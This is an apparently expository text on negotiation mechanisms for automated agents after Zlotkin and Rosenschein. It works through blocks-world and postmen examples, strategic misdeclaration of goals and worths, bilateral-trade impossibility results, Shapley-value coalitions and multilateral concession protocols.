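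The simplest solution is to limit the cost of each plan separately. If the protocol allows only plans that cost at most 100, for example, the earlier proof works again, provided these plans include at least one acceptable deal. The limit may exclude some useful deals, but it guarantees that the remaining ones include an efficient deal.

Multi-plan deals don't need such a limit for an efficient deal to exist. Some sequence of acceptable deals has sums of utilities that approach the least upper bound for all acceptable deals. If the cost of one plan grows without limit along the sequence, its probability must shrink towards zero, or the total expected cost would exceed w₁ + w₂. The plan's expected benefit then also shrinks towards zero, although its expected cost may not. The other plan has only finitely many possible combinations of costs, so at least one combination keeps recurring. In the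 limit, both agents do at least as well by always carrying out a plan with those costs.

The same argument applies to the work an agent does after winning in a semi-cooperative deal. If the cost of that work grows without limit, the agent's chance of winning must shrink towards zero, and both agents do at least as well if that agent never wins.

The worths must be finite too. If an agent would do any amount of work to achieve its goal, w₁ + w₂ places no limit on the work in the joint plan. For tidy agents, the total work they offer to do can serve as the limit instead. In the encounter with the grey blocks, each agent offered to do 6 operations, so they need to consider only plans with at most 12.

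### A sequence of improvements that never ends

Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove a similar theorem for task oriented domains. They start from the conflict deal, which both agents accept. There may be a better deal, and then one better still. They argue that this chain of improvements must end because an agent's utility can't exceed its stand-alone cost, which is what it saves if the other agent does all its work.

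This conclusion doesn't follow from the limit on utility. An agent's utility could rise forever without exceeding 1, for example from 1/2 to 3/4 to 7/8, halving the distance to 1 each time.

The theorem is still true, because the number of pure deals is finite. Each task goes to agent 1, to agent 2 or to both, so there are 3ⁿ pure deals for n tasks, or 729 for the six addresses on the ring road. A chain of improvements can't return to an earlier deal, since every deal in it is better than the ones before. It therefore ends after at most 3ⁿ deals, and no other deal improves on the last one.

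The argument from bounded utility would have worked in Zlotkin and Rosenschein's 1989 model of the postmen. Road lengths in that model are whole numbers, so each improvement raises the sum of the agents' utilities by at least 1. The sum has an upper limit, so only a finite number of improvements are possible. The 1996 definition also allows fractional costs, so the proof requires the argument from the number of deals.

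For mixed deals, Zlotkin and Rosenschein do use the finite number of pure deals. The tasks can be divided in only finitely many ways, even though the probability in a lottery can take infinitely many values. As with joint plans, they choose the lowest-cost division that meets the sum and min conditions. The conflict deal meets both conditions, so at least one division always qualifies.

Neither theorem guarantees that the agents gain anything, as the pure deals on the ring road showed.

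### Finding a highest product

A product maximizing mechanism needs a deal with the highest product of utilities, and the same reasoning shows that one exists. For each plan, the product changes continuously with the lottery probabilities, so some acceptable deal has the highest product for that plan. There are finitely many plans, so at least one deal has the highest product overall. The argument for multi-plan deals also applies, because the product can't fall if neither agent's utility falls.

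If the highest product is positive, any deal that reaches it is Pareto optimal, because making one agent better off without making the other worse off would raise the product further.

Several deals may tie for the highest product of utilities, even when the agents can use lotteries. Suppose that agent 1's goal is worth 5 and agent 2's is worth 13. They can achieve both goals together at a cost of 4 each, or one agent can achieve both alone at a cost of 12. Working together gives them utilities of 1 and 9. If agent 1 does all the work with probability 1/6 and agent 2 does it otherwise, each has an expected utility of 3. Both deals have a product of 9, and no lottery over the roles in either plan has a higher one. Under the rule that breaks ties by the sum of utilities, the agents work together, although agent 1 would prefer the lottery.

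A multi-plan deal removes this tie. If the agents toss a fair coin between the two deals, their expected utilities are 2 and 6, and the product rises to 12. (They can do better still by tossing an unfair coin between working together and having agent 2 do everything.)

More generally, two multi-plan deals that give the agents different utilities cannot tie for the highest product, unless that product is zero. If they did, a fair coin toss between them would have a higher product. That toss might involve more than two plans, but some lottery over at most two would give both agents at least as much utility. A graph with one agent's utility on each axis shows why. Each combination of plan and roles is a point on the graph, and lotteries over these points fill a polygon (or a line segment, if the points all lie on one line). Every efficient lottery lies on the edge of this shape, and each point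 on the edge is a mixture of at most two corners. Letting agents randomise between plans therefore rules out such ties in the same way as Nash's assumption of convexity.

### When every product is zero

If every acceptable deal leaves at least one agent with zero utility, every product is zero and the product rule can't distinguish between them. This happens with pure deals in the earlier example of two postmen with letters for the same address:

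| Deal | Agent 1's utility | Agent 2's utility | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both postmen go | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1 takes both letters | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Agent 2 takes both letters | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Here the conflict deal ties with the two deals that save a trip for the highest product of utilities. A mechanism based only on the product could therefore send both postmen to the same address. Breaking the tie by the sum of utilities rules out the conflict deal and leaves a choice between the two efficient deals. The formal definition in the task-oriented paper has the same effect, because it is limited to deals in the negotiation set.

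Lotteries don't always prevent the problem. Suppose agent 1 values white on black at 2, exactly what it would cost to achieve, while agent 2 values black on white at 12. Agent 1 gains nothing even if it wins the toss, so the product of their utilities is zero whatever the odds. Agent 2's expected utility is 5 with a fair coin but 10 if it always wins, and agent 1 is no worse off. The rule that breaks ties by the sum of utilities selects the deal in which agent 2 always wins, the only efficient coin toss.

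## What happens when agents hide their goals or how much they value them?

A postman who hides a letter has to deliver it himself, because nobody else knows it exists. In a state oriented domain, another agent may unknowingly achieve a hidden goal while pursuing its own. Zlotkin and Rosenschein found profitable lies in both cooperative encounters and conflicts, under every kind of deal they had defined. They also studied agents that know each other's goals but not how much the other values them. In both settings, the agents make their declarations before they negotiate, as the postmen did.

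### Declaring an easier goal

The costs in Zlotkin and Rosenschein's main example are consistent with a table that starts with a black block in slot 1, a white block in slot 2 and two stacked grey blocks in slot 3. Agent 1 wants a grey block at the bottom of slot 2 with the black block on it. Agent 2 wants a grey block at the bottom of slot 1 with the white block on it. Either agent would need 8 operations to achieve its goal alone, and each values its goal at 8. Together they can achieve both goals in 8 operations, with one agent doing 2 and the other 6. Honest agents toss a fair coin for the roles, so each expects to do 4 operations and has an expected utility of 4.

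Now agent 1 claims that it would accept the black block on top of any block in slot 2. It could do this alone in 2 operations by putting the black block on the white one. Its declared worth therefore falls to 2, and it appears unable to accept a deal that requires more than 2 operations from it. The only remaining deal gives agent 1 the role that takes 2 operations and agent 2 the role that takes 6. Agent 2 accepts because it would need 8 operations alone.

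The blocks still end up where agent 1 wants them. Agent 2's goal uses the white block and one grey block in slot 1, so only the other grey block is left to support the black one. Agent 1's real utility rises from 4 to 8 − 2 = 6, and agent 2's falls from 4 to 2.

Whether the lie works depends on agent 2's goal. If agent 2 only wanted slot 1 to be empty, the agents could satisfy both declared goals by moving the black block onto the white one, and agent 1's lie would have kept it from achieving its real goal.

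As Zlotkin and Rosenschein say, the lie is useful whichever kind of deal the protocol allows, but it gains agent 1 less with multi-plan deals, where a weighted coin toss chooses between two joint plans. Agent 1's declared utility was zero under the deal above, and the product rule can now improve on that. With probability 1/4, agent 2 puts the black block on the white one and agent 1 does nothing. Agent 1's declared utility rises to 1/2 and agent 2's falls to 1. But agent 1 doesn't actually want that arrangement, so it benefits only the other 3/4 of the time, and its real utility is 3/4 × 6 = 4.5.

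They also suggest that agent 1 could lie by declaring an entirely different goal, that slot 3 is empty and nothing is on top of the black block. Agent 1 would need 4 operations to achieve this alone. They say this lie forces the agents into the same deal as before, but it doesn't, because the black block could also end up on top of the stack in slot 1, for example. Four final arrangements satisfy both declared goals in 8 operations, and only one satisfies agent 1's real goal. If the agents chose among the four at random, agent 1 would do 2 operations for a one-in-four chance of success, and its expected utility would be 8/4 − 2 = 0.

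### Better odds in a conflict

When agents toss a coin to decide whose goal to pursue, an agent can improve its odds by lying. In the earlier conflict, the agents want the same block in different slots, but both want to reverse the stack in slot 4. If each goal is worth only its stand-alone cost of 10, honest agents who reverse the stack together before a fair toss each expect a utility of (10 − 2)/2 − 2 = 2.

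Agent 1 now claims not to care which slot the reversed stack is in. It could then build the stack in an empty slot with 4 operations instead of 8, which reduces its declared worth to 6. The agents still reverse the stack in slot 4, because agent 2 insists on that. But agent 1 now appears to do the same joint work for a smaller prize, so the product rule raises its chance of winning to 5/8. Its real utility is 5/8 × 8 − 2 = 3. (Zlotkin and Rosenschein also give the declared cost as 6, but they calculate with 8 and so find a smaller gain.)

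A liar can do this even if the two goals have nothing in common. In the earlier multi-plan deal, each agent wants a different stack reversed, and both work on the winner's stack after the coin toss. Here, agent 1's stack is in slot 2, agent 2's is in slot 1, and each goal is worth only its stand-alone cost of 8. Each agent does 2 operations whoever wins, so if agent 1 wins with probability q, its utility is 8q − 2 and agent 2's is 8(1 − q) − 2. The product of these utilities is highest with a fair coin, which gives each agent a utility of 2.

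Agent 1 now falsely claims that it would be just as happy to have a certain white block alone in slot 2. Suppose that this block is on top of the stack in slot 1. One agent could do this in 6 operations, including taking the two blocks out of slot 2, so agent 1's declared worth falls from 8 to 6. Two agents would also need 6 operations, since three blocks have to move, but they can reverse the stack in only 4. If agent 1 wins the toss, they will therefore reverse the stack, which is its real goal.

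Agent 1's declared utility is now 6q − 2, and agent 2's is still 8(1 − q) − 2 = 6 − 8q. Zlotkin and Rosenschein set q at 4/7, which makes these two equal. But their mechanism is supposed to maximise the product:

(6q − 2)(6 − 8q) = −48q² + 52q − 12

This is highest at q = 52/96 = 13/24. Agent 1's real utility is then 8 × 13/24 − 2 = 7/3, which is less than they calculated but more than the 2 it would get by telling the truth.

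| Declaration and coin | Agent 1 wins with probability | Agent 1's declared utility | Agent 1's real utility | Agent 2's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, fair coin | 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lie, equal declared utilities | 4/7 | 10/7 | 18/7 | 10/7 |
| Lie, highest product | 13/24 | 5/4 | 7/3 | 5/3 |

Agent 1 can't safely go much further. An alternative that took fewer operations would give it better odds, but if one agent could reach the alternative in 4 operations, the pair would need no more operations for it than for the real goal. The agents might then carry out the alternative, which is worth nothing to agent 1.

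Zlotkin and Rosenschein did not find an incentive compatible mechanism for state oriented domains in which goals are private.

### Known goals, private worth

Sometimes an agent's goal is obvious, but its worth, meaning how much the agent values that goal, is private. If two agents approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends, each can see that the other wants to cross, but not how long it is willing to wait. The goals and stand-alone costs are common knowledge, and some joint plan achieves both goals. The agents declare their worths and negotiate over mixed joint plans.

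Let T be the total cost of the cheapest joint plan that achieves both goals, and let d₁ and d₂ be the declared worths. A product maximizing mechanism splits the declared gain, d₁ + d₂ − T, equally if some lottery over the roles allows it. Agent 1's expected cost is then

(T + d₁ − d₂)/2

so it saves half a unit of work for every unit by which it lowers its declaration. But if the two declarations add up to less than T, the agents have no deal at all. This is a free rider problem, because each agent wants the other to admit that it cares.

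*Strict* and *tolerant* mechanisms, introduced in *Negotiation with incomplete information about worth* (1993), handle low declarations differently. They share two rules:

- If both agents declare at least their stand-alone costs, they negotiate using the declared worths.
- If only one does, that agent decides what happens. It can make the other a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and must pursue its own goal alone if the other refuses. It can also go ahead alone without making an offer.

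If both declare less than their stand-alone costs, the strict mechanism ends in conflict and nobody does anything. The tolerant mechanism lets them negotiate anyway, since two agents may be able to afford together what neither would pay for alone. (The published rules require a declaration "greater than" stand-alone cost in the first case, but the analysis works only if an equal one counts too.)

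Zlotkin and Rosenschein recommend two strategies. Write wᵢ for an agent's true worth, cᵢ for its stand-alone cost and M for the cost of the cheaper role. The *minimum-sufficient strategy* is to declare

min(wᵢ, max(cᵢ, M))

This is the lowest declaration that keeps an agreement possible, unless the agent's true worth is even lower. It is meant for encounters in which at least one agent benefits from the other's presence. In a symmetric compromise, where both agents would rather be alone, the two stand-alone costs add up to less than T. The *minimum-concession strategy* divides the shortfall equally, so each agent declares

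min(wᵢ, cᵢ + (T − c₁ − c₂)/2)

The agents can tell which strategy applies because they know each other's stand-alone costs. Zlotkin and Rosenschein judge the results as follows:

| Encounter | Case | Strict | Tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric cooperative | Both goals are worth pursuing alone | efficient and stable | efficient and stable |
| | Only one is | efficient and stable | efficient and stable |
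| | Neither is | stable only | efficient only |
| Non-symmetric | The compromising agent can afford the cheaper role | efficient and stable | efficient and stable |
| | It cannot | stable only | stable only |
| | The other agent's goal is not worth pursuing alone | efficient and stable | efficient and stable |
| Symmetric compromise | Both can make the equal concession | efficient and stable | efficient and stable |
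| | One cannot, though its goal is worth pursuing alone | neither | neither |
| | One agent's goal is not worth pursuing alone | efficient and stable | efficient and stable |

The mechanisms differ only in the third row. In the black and white blocks example, each agent would need 8 operations alone, and the joint plan's two roles take 2 and 6. If each goal is worth only 6 and both agents declare 6, the strict mechanism ends in conflict. Under the tolerant mechanism, each agent expects to do 4 operations and gain 2. But if agent 2 knew that agent 1 would declare 6, it could declare 2. The declarations would still cover the joint plan's 8 operations, and agent 2 would do 2 operations and gain 4, leaving agent 1 with no gain. If both agents tried this, they would have no deal.

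The row with no good result under either mechanism includes an encounter that agents with full information can settle. In the compromise with the grey blocks, each stand-alone cost is 2 and the joint plan costs 8. The recommended concession is therefore to declare 4. If the goals are worth 3 and 6, the agents declare 3 and 4, for a total of 7, which is one less than the plan costs. Agent 2 would have gained 1 by declaring 5. Both agents could declare up to 6, as tidy agents would, but each would then have a reason to declare a little less.

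Zlotkin and Rosenschein conjecture, but do not prove, that adding semi-cooperative or multi-plan deals would make this case efficient and stable, as well as the one in which the lower-cost role costs the compromising agent more than its goal is worth.

### Two doubts about the table

The first row is stable only if an agent that gets to decide is suspicious of low declarations. Suppose that both goals in the block example are worth 10. If both agents declare 8, each expects to do 4 operations and gain 6. If agent 1 declares 2 instead, agent 2 gets to decide. Agent 2 would need 8 operations to achieve its goal alone, so if it believes the declaration, it does better to offer agent 1 the role with 2 operations and do the other 6 itself. Agent 1 then gains 8. Agent 2 has a good reason to believe the declaration, because an agent that follows the recommended strategy declares less than 8 only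 when its goal is truly worth that amount.

Agent 2 could deter this lie by always going ahead alone. But the second row is efficient only if the deciding agent makes an offer to an agent whose worth really is low. So a designer has to trade one entry in the table against the other, or find an offer that works well enough in both cases.

The other doubt is about Zlotkin and Rosenschein's assumption that a rational agent never declares more than its goal is worth. Under these rules, it might. When both goals are worth 6, agent 1 can declare 8 while agent 2 declares 6. Agent 1 may then make the final offer even under the strict mechanism. It can propose that agent 2 do 5.5 operations on average and do the other 2.5 itself. Agent 2 still gains, and agent 1 gains 3.5 instead of nothing. The "stable" entry for the strict mechanism in the third row therefore holds only if agents can't exaggerate.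 Exaggeration is risky because an agent whose offer is refused has to do 8 operations for a goal worth 6.

The 1996 paper also contradicts itself about honesty. Zlotkin and Rosenschein conclude that they constructed "incentive compatible mechanisms to be used when worths are unknown". But at the end of their analysis, they correctly say that the mechanism is not incentive compatible, since agents declare whatever worths the recommended strategy prescribes and not their true ones. Where the recommended strategy is in equilibrium, the revelation principle suggests a repair in which the mechanism asks for true worths and applies the strategy on the agents' behalf. This would not help where the strategy is unstable.

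### The tolerant mechanism as a sale

Zlotkin and Rosenschein play down the instability of the tolerant mechanism because an agent would need to know its opponent's strategy, and how much the opponent values its goals, to be sure of gaining by a lie. But a company programs its agent for many encounters, so a lie only has to benefit the agent on average.

Suppose that neither agent can achieve its goal alone, and that the joint plan has one role that costs 1 and another that costs nothing. The agents' worths are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and each agent knows only its own. If agent 2 declares its true worth and agent 1, whose true worth is w₁, declares d, they agree with probability d, and agent 1's cost when they agree averages 3d/4. Agent 1's expected utility is therefore d(w₁ − 3d/4), which is highest at d = 2w₁/3. By declaring two thirds of its worth, agent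 1 raises its average gain from 1/12 to 1/9, while agent 2's falls from 1/12 to 1/27.

To find out what happens when both agents shade their declarations, it helps to notice that this is a familiar game. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, studied a buyer and a seller who submit sealed offers. In their split-the-difference version, the object changes hands if the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, at a price halfway between the two. Let agent 1 be the buyer, with w₁ as its value for the object and d₁ as its offer. Let agent 2 be a seller who values the object at 1 − w₂ and asks for 1 − d₂. They trade exactly when d₁ + d₂ is at least 1, and the price is

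(d₁ + 1 − d₂)/2

which is agent 1's expected cost under the tolerant mechanism. The seller's profit likewise equals agent 2's utility, so the two games are the same.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, report the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found for evenly spread values. Translated back into declarations, each agent follows the same rule:

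d = 2w/3 + 1/12

Comparing what agent 1 gains and loses from a slightly higher declaration confirms this. If agent 2 follows the rule, its declarations are spread evenly between 1/12 and 3/4, with a density of 3/2. Raising d₁ by a small ε adds agreements with probability 3ε/2, each worth w₁ − d₁ to agent 1. It also raises agent 1's cost by ε/2 in the agreements it would have reached anyway, which occur with probability (3/2)(d₁ − 1/4). The two effects balance when 2(w₁ − d₁) = d₁ − 1/4, which gives the rule above.

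The declarations add up to at least 1 only if w₁ + w₂ is at least 5/4. Two agents with worths of 0.6 could share a gain of 0.2, but each declares about 0.48, so they fail to agree. Agreement would be worthwhile in half of all encounters, but the agents reach it in only 9/32 of them. They miss only the least valuable deals, so their expected total gain is 9/64, compared with 1/6 if they made every worthwhile deal.

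To calculate the 9/64, let x = 2 − w₁ − w₂. The total gain is 1 − x, the density of x is x when x ≤ 1, and the agents agree when x ≤ 3/4. Integrating x(1 − x) from 0 to 3/4 gives 9/32 − 9/64 = 9/64. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives 1/6.

### Why no other rules can be fully efficient

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that better rules can't recover the rest of the gain. If the two traders' values are independent and spread over overlapping intervals with no gaps, no mechanism can do all three of these things without an outside subsidy: let them trade whenever the buyer values the object more, give both a reason to be honest, and leave neither expecting to lose by taking part.

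A short calculation shows why in this example. By the revelation principle, we need only consider mechanisms that make honesty an equilibrium. Let U(w) be the expected utility of an honest agent with worth w. If this agent imitated one with a slightly lower worth w′, it would get the same chance of agreement and expected cost as that agent, but would value each agreement more by w − w′. To keep it honest, U must therefore rise with w at a rate equal to the chance of agreement.

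In an efficient mechanism, an agent with worth w reaches agreement whenever the other's worth is at least 1 − w, which has probability w. So U(w) must be at least w²/2, and its average over all worths is at least 1/6. Two agents therefore need at least 1/3 between them to stay honest, but cooperation creates only 1/6 on average, so an outsider would have to supply at least another 1/6.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also show that the average gain per agreement must be at least 1/2 in this example, whatever the rules. If the agents agreed whenever it was worthwhile, the average would be only 1/3, so any workable mechanism must miss some of the smaller deals. The split-the-difference equilibrium achieves an expected gain of 9/64, the highest possible under any rules. The tolerant mechanism is therefore as good as any in this example, provided that its designers recommend declaring 2w/3 + 1/12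 instead of the true worth, w.

A simpler protocol, in which the only deal is a fair coin toss for the two roles and each agent accepts or refuses it, does nearly as well. An agent should accept exactly when its worth is at least 1/2, whatever the other agent does, so honesty is a dominant strategy. The agents then agree in a quarter of encounters and gain a combined 1/2 on average when they do, for an expected total gain of 1/8. Designers can recommend this strategy without knowing how worths are distributed.

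### Where a joint plan differs from a sale

A joint plan that serves both agents resembles a shared purchase more than a sale. Barbieri and Malueg (2008), in *Profit-Maximizing Sale of a Discrete Public Good*, analyse two players who privately pledge money towards something both will enjoy, such as a swimming pool for a homeowners' association. If the pledges fall short of the price, the players get their money back, and if they exceed it, the collector keeps the excess. The tolerant mechanism instead returns any excess to the agents by reducing their work.

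When the price is 1 and the players' values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, in one equilibrium each player with a value w of at least 1/3 pledges w/2 + 1/6. The purchase then goes ahead only if the values add up to at least 4/3, and the players together keep an expected gain of 8/81.

| Rules | When the agents agree | Expected total gain to the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | worths add up to at least 1 | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 |
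| Tolerant mechanism, linear equilibrium | worths add up to at least 5/4 | 9/64 ≈ 0.141 |
| Fair coin toss for the roles, or nothing | both worths are at least 1/2 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| Pledges, with the excess kept | worths add up to at least 4/3 | 8/81 ≈ 0.099 |
| Strict mechanism | never | 0 |

The pledging game has many other equilibria. *Efficient Equilibria in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism with Private Information* (Laussel and Palfrey, 2003) describes several families of them. The tolerant mechanism also has more than one equilibrium. In one of them, every agent declares 1/2 if its worth is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Having multiple equilibria is another reason for the designers to publish a recommended strategy.

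Buyers and sellers also have money, which domain theory excludes. The limit of 9/64 still applies, because traders could use payments to do anything the agents can do with lotteries over roles. In this example, the lottery replaces money perfectly, since it can give an agent any expected cost from 0 to 1. If both roles cost something, a lottery can't reduce an agent's expected cost below that of the lower-cost role, so agents may lose deals that traders with money could make.

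The lack of money also rules out one way around the theorem. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention an earlier mechanism, by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, that achieves efficiency and honest reporting without a subsidy but leaves some participants expecting to lose. Companies at a standards meeting might accept that, since they don't yet know what their agents' goals will be worth and could expect to gain overall. But in the example, an agent whose goal is worth zero would have to pay 1/12 on average while almost never reaching an agreement. Without money or a joint plan to work on, it has no way to pay the other agent.

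The theorem and the table also use different tests of stability. Zlotkin and Rosenschein fix the two worths and ask whether either agent could gain by changing its declaration. Myerson and Satterthwaite ask whether an agent could gain on average when it knows its own worth but only the probabilities of the other's. Myerson and Satterthwaite's test suits private information better, but the designers must know those probabilities, which domain theory doesn't supply.

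Finally, the theorem applies only if the agents are unsure whether they have anything to gain, as Figueroa (2026) states explicitly in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*. If both agents are known to value their goals enough to pursue them alone, and doing so would not affect the other agent, cooperation saves exactly c₁ + c₂ − T whatever the worths are. The rules can then divide this saving without requiring the agents to declare their worths. Even when the agents are unsure, an efficient outcome may still be possible if worths can take only a few values. In one of Myerson and Satterthwaite's examples, the seller values the object at either 1 or 4 and the buyer at either 0 or 3. If the price is fixed at 2 and either may refuse, they trade exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

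## Does the theory extend to many agents and to hard planning problems?

Most of the results so far concern two agents that know the lowest cost of any set of tasks. With three agents, two may do better by making a deal that leaves out the third. Finding the lowest cost is also a planning problem that may be too hard to solve exactly.

### Groups that can leave others out

In 1994, Zlotkin and Rosenschein took up the case of many agents in *Coalition, Cryptography, and Stability*. They start with three agents that push tiles into holes on a grid. Working alone, each agent would need 7 steps to fill its own hole. If agent 1 works with agent 2 or agent 3, each partner needs only 1 step and saves 6. Agents 2 and 3 cannot help each other. If all three cooperate, agent 1 fills both of the others' holes in 3 steps, and one of them fills agent 1's hole in 1 step. This saves 17 steps in total, the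 most possible, but agent 1 saves only 4 and would rather have a single partner.

A *coalition game* describes such situations by giving every group S of agents a value v(S), the most that its members can save by working together. In a subadditive task oriented domain, where pooling tasks never costs more than doing them separately, this is

v(S) = (sum of the members' stand-alone costs) − (cost of all their tasks together)

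Merging two groups never lowers their total saving, so efficiency requires all the agents to cooperate. They still have to agree on how to divide the saving. *Coalition rationality* requires that the members of every group S together get at least v(S), so that no group gains by leaving. Game theorists call the set of divisions that meet this condition the *core*.

Sometimes no division passes the test. Suppose three roads lead from the post office, each with one house 1 unit away and another 2 units away. Roads of length 1 also connect the three outer houses to each other. Each of three postmen has letters for both houses on a different road.

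| Postmen who cooperate | Stand-alone costs | Joint round | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Any two | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| All three | 12 | 8 | 4 |

Each pair must get at least 3, so the totals for the three pairs add up to at least 9. That sum counts every postman twice, so together the three postmen would need at least 4½, but they have only 4.

If they divide the saving as 1, 1 and 2, postmen 1 and 2 can leave and save 1½ each. Postman 3 can then offer postman 2 a saving of 2 and keep 1. Postman 1, left with nothing, can propose that all three cooperate again, with savings of ¼, 2¼ and 1½. But postmen 1 and 3 would do better as a pair, and so on. The designers could stop this with a fairly small fine. If each postman saves 4/3, a pair gains only 1/3 by leaving, so fining the pair 1/3 is enough.

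### Dividing the saving among many

The product rule divides the saving equally between two agents, but with more agents an equal division can reward one that contributes nothing. Suppose postmen 1 and 2 have letters for the same house, 1 unit from the post office, and postman 3 has a letter for a house 1 unit from the post office in another direction. The total saving is 2, and the product of utilities is highest when each postman gets 2/3. Postmen 1 and 2 would do better to make a deal without postman 3 and save 1 each.

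Zlotkin and Rosenschein instead used the *Shapley value*. An agent's Shapley value is the saving it adds when it joins the group, averaged over all possible orders in which the agents could join one at a time. In the last example, the first two postmen get 1 each and the third gets nothing. With only two agents, each gets half the saving, as under the product rule.

Postmen 1, 2 and 3 each have one letter to deliver, to houses 1, 2 and 3 units along a single road respectively. One of them can deliver all three letters by walking 6 units there and back, which saves 6 of the 12 they would walk separately. If they join the group in random order, whoever joins first adds the 2 units of walking for the first stretch of road. Each is equally likely to be first, so each bears 2/3 of a unit on average. Only postmen 2 and 3 need the second stretch, so they bear 1 unit each for it, and postman 3 bears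 all 2 units for the last.

| Postman | Stand-alone cost | Expected cost | Saving | Chance of making the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 1/9 |
| 2 | 4 | 5/3 | 7/3 | 5/18 |
| 3 | 6 | 11/3 | 7/3 | 11/18 |

The mechanism needs no money, because it sets each agent's expected cost through an all-or-nothing lottery. One agent does all the work, and each agent's chance of being chosen is its average added cost divided by the cost of everybody's tasks. This always works in a subadditive task oriented domain, because an agent's added cost is never below zero or above its stand-alone cost. In the tile example, which is not task oriented, agent 1's Shapley value is 9⅔ steps. No lottery could give agent 1 that value, because it would save only 7 steps even if it did nothing.

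The division on the single road is also coalition rational. For instance, postmen 2 and 3 together save 14/3 under it, but would save only 4 as a pair on their own. Zlotkin and Rosenschein use a theorem that Shapley published in 1971 to show that this method of division is coalition rational whenever costs are concave. In any order of joining, a member of a group that joins after some outsiders adds no more cost than it would have added without them. The group's members therefore add no more cost in total than they would on their own. This is true for every order, so it is also true on average. The division among the three postmen with connected roads is not coalition rational because their costs are not concave. The second postman to join adds 1 unit to the round, and the third adds 3.

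### Drawing an order that nobody can rig

To compute the Shapley value directly, the agents need the cost of every possible group's tasks, and 20 agents can form more than a million groups. Zlotkin and Rosenschein instead draw one random order of the agents and set the lottery's odds by what each agent adds in that order. Each agent's expected saving stays the same, and 20 agents need only 20 costs.

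No agent wants to be first, because it would add its whole stand-alone cost and save nothing. In a concave domain, every agent wants to be as late as possible, so some might conspire to put another first. The mechanism uses cryptography to prevent this. Each agent chooses a random order, encrypts it and sends it to all the others. Once an agent has received all the encrypted orders, it sends out its key, and the agents combine the orders by applying one after another. If at least one agent chose its order at random, every final order is equally likely, whatever the others planned.

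But an agent that waits for the other keys can work out the final order before it sends its own. If it is at the front, it can withhold its key and hope for a new draw. The designers therefore need to penalize agents that withhold their keys, and to use an encryption method that prevents an agent from revealing a different order by sending a different key.

The 1994 paper assumes that agents know each other's tasks. Yagodnick and Rosenschein later dropped this assumption and found that agents still cannot gain from decoys in concave domains under the Shapley mechanism. Invented tasks can only reduce the work that the other agents' tasks add to the total, so the others are no worse off. Since the total real work has not fallen, the liar cannot have gained. For domains that are not concave, they found no rule for safe decoys in larger groups as simple as the one for two agents.

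### What counts as a concession?

The one-step protocol and its product rule work for any number of agents. Each agent submits a deal, and the deal with the highest product of utilities wins. The monotonic concession protocol is harder to extend because a concession between two agents is an offer that the other agent likes better, and with three agents an offer can be better for one of the others and worse for another. *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) keeps the rounds of simultaneous offers and ends the talks when all the other agents value one agent's proposal at least as much as their own proposals. It then compares seven definitions of a concession, which are equivalent when there are two agents and neither proposes a deal that another deal dominates.

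An example with three possible deals shows how they differ. Each agent is currently proposing the deal with its own number:

| | Deal 1 | Deal 2 | Deal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's utility | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent 2's utility | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Agent 3's utility | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose agent 1 switches its proposal from deal 1 to deal 3. Whether this is a concession depends on the definition:

| Concession | What the new proposal must do | Is this one? | Do talks always end? | Can someone always concede? |
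|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | be better for every other agent | no | yes | no |
| Weak | be better for at least one other | yes | no | yes |
| Pareto | be better for one other and worse for none | no | yes | no |
| Utilitarian | raise the others' total utility | yes, from 4 to 5 | yes | yes |
| Egalitarian | raise the lowest utility among the others | yes, from 1 to 2 | yes | no |
| Nash | raise the product of the others' utilities | yes, from 3 to 6 | yes | if every deal gives positive utility |
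| Egocentric | lower the proposer's own utility | yes, from 2 to 1 | yes | yes |

Weak concessions can go on forever, because an agent can alternate between an offer that pleases one opponent and an offer that pleases another. The last column covers deadlock, where the agents have not agreed and none of them has a permitted concession available.

The Pareto entry in that column has an odd history. Endriss's original counterexample was wrong, because one of its agents could in fact concede. Endriss, in *Errata*, withdrew it and called the question open. The example above settles it. Whichever agent changes its proposal, and whichever deal it changes to, one of the other two is worse off, so nobody can make a Pareto concession. (None of the agents is proposing its favourite deal, but the protocol allows this.)

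The agents also need to detect cheating. Only with strong concessions can the opponents catch every violation by each checking its own utility. With weak and Pareto concessions, the agents that benefit must also say so honestly. Egocentric concessions avoid both endless talks and deadlock, but only the proposer can tell whether it has made one.

Zeuthen's strategy is no easier to extend. One natural version measures an agent's risk by the worst of the current proposals and requires the agent with the lowest risk to concede. Endriss gives an example in which that agent has no concession that changes any opponent's risk or raises its own, so the negotiation cannot continue. In another version, the agent whose proposal has the lowest product must concede, but such a proposal may already be acceptable to everybody, so the agents can settle on an inefficient deal. Endriss leaves a full analysis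 of strategies to future work.

### The planning problem inside every cost

Zlotkin and Rosenschein wanted mechanisms to require little computation, but they didn't count the work of finding a good plan. In the coalition paper, they argue that a mechanism's difficulty should be measured relative to the planning an agent would have to do alone.

This comparison leaves out the difficulty of finding a postman's shortest round, which is the travelling salesman problem. On a map with a direct road between every two places, a postman with 5 letters has 60 possible rounds to compare. If ten such postmen pool their letters, they have 50 letters and more than 10⁶⁴ possible rounds. Good algorithms solve many large cases without checking every round, but the problem is NP-hard, so a method that was fast on every map would yield fast methods for a huge range of other problems. Even the random-order shortcut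 needs the length of the shortest round for the full list.

How hard the computation is depends on the map and the kind of deal. On a map without loops, the shortest round trip is easy to find. With pure deals, two agents with 20 tasks between them have 3²⁰ divisions to consider, or about 3.5 billion, and each requires calculating two costs. An all-or-nothing deal in a subadditive domain requires calculating only three costs, one for each agent's own list and one for the combined list.

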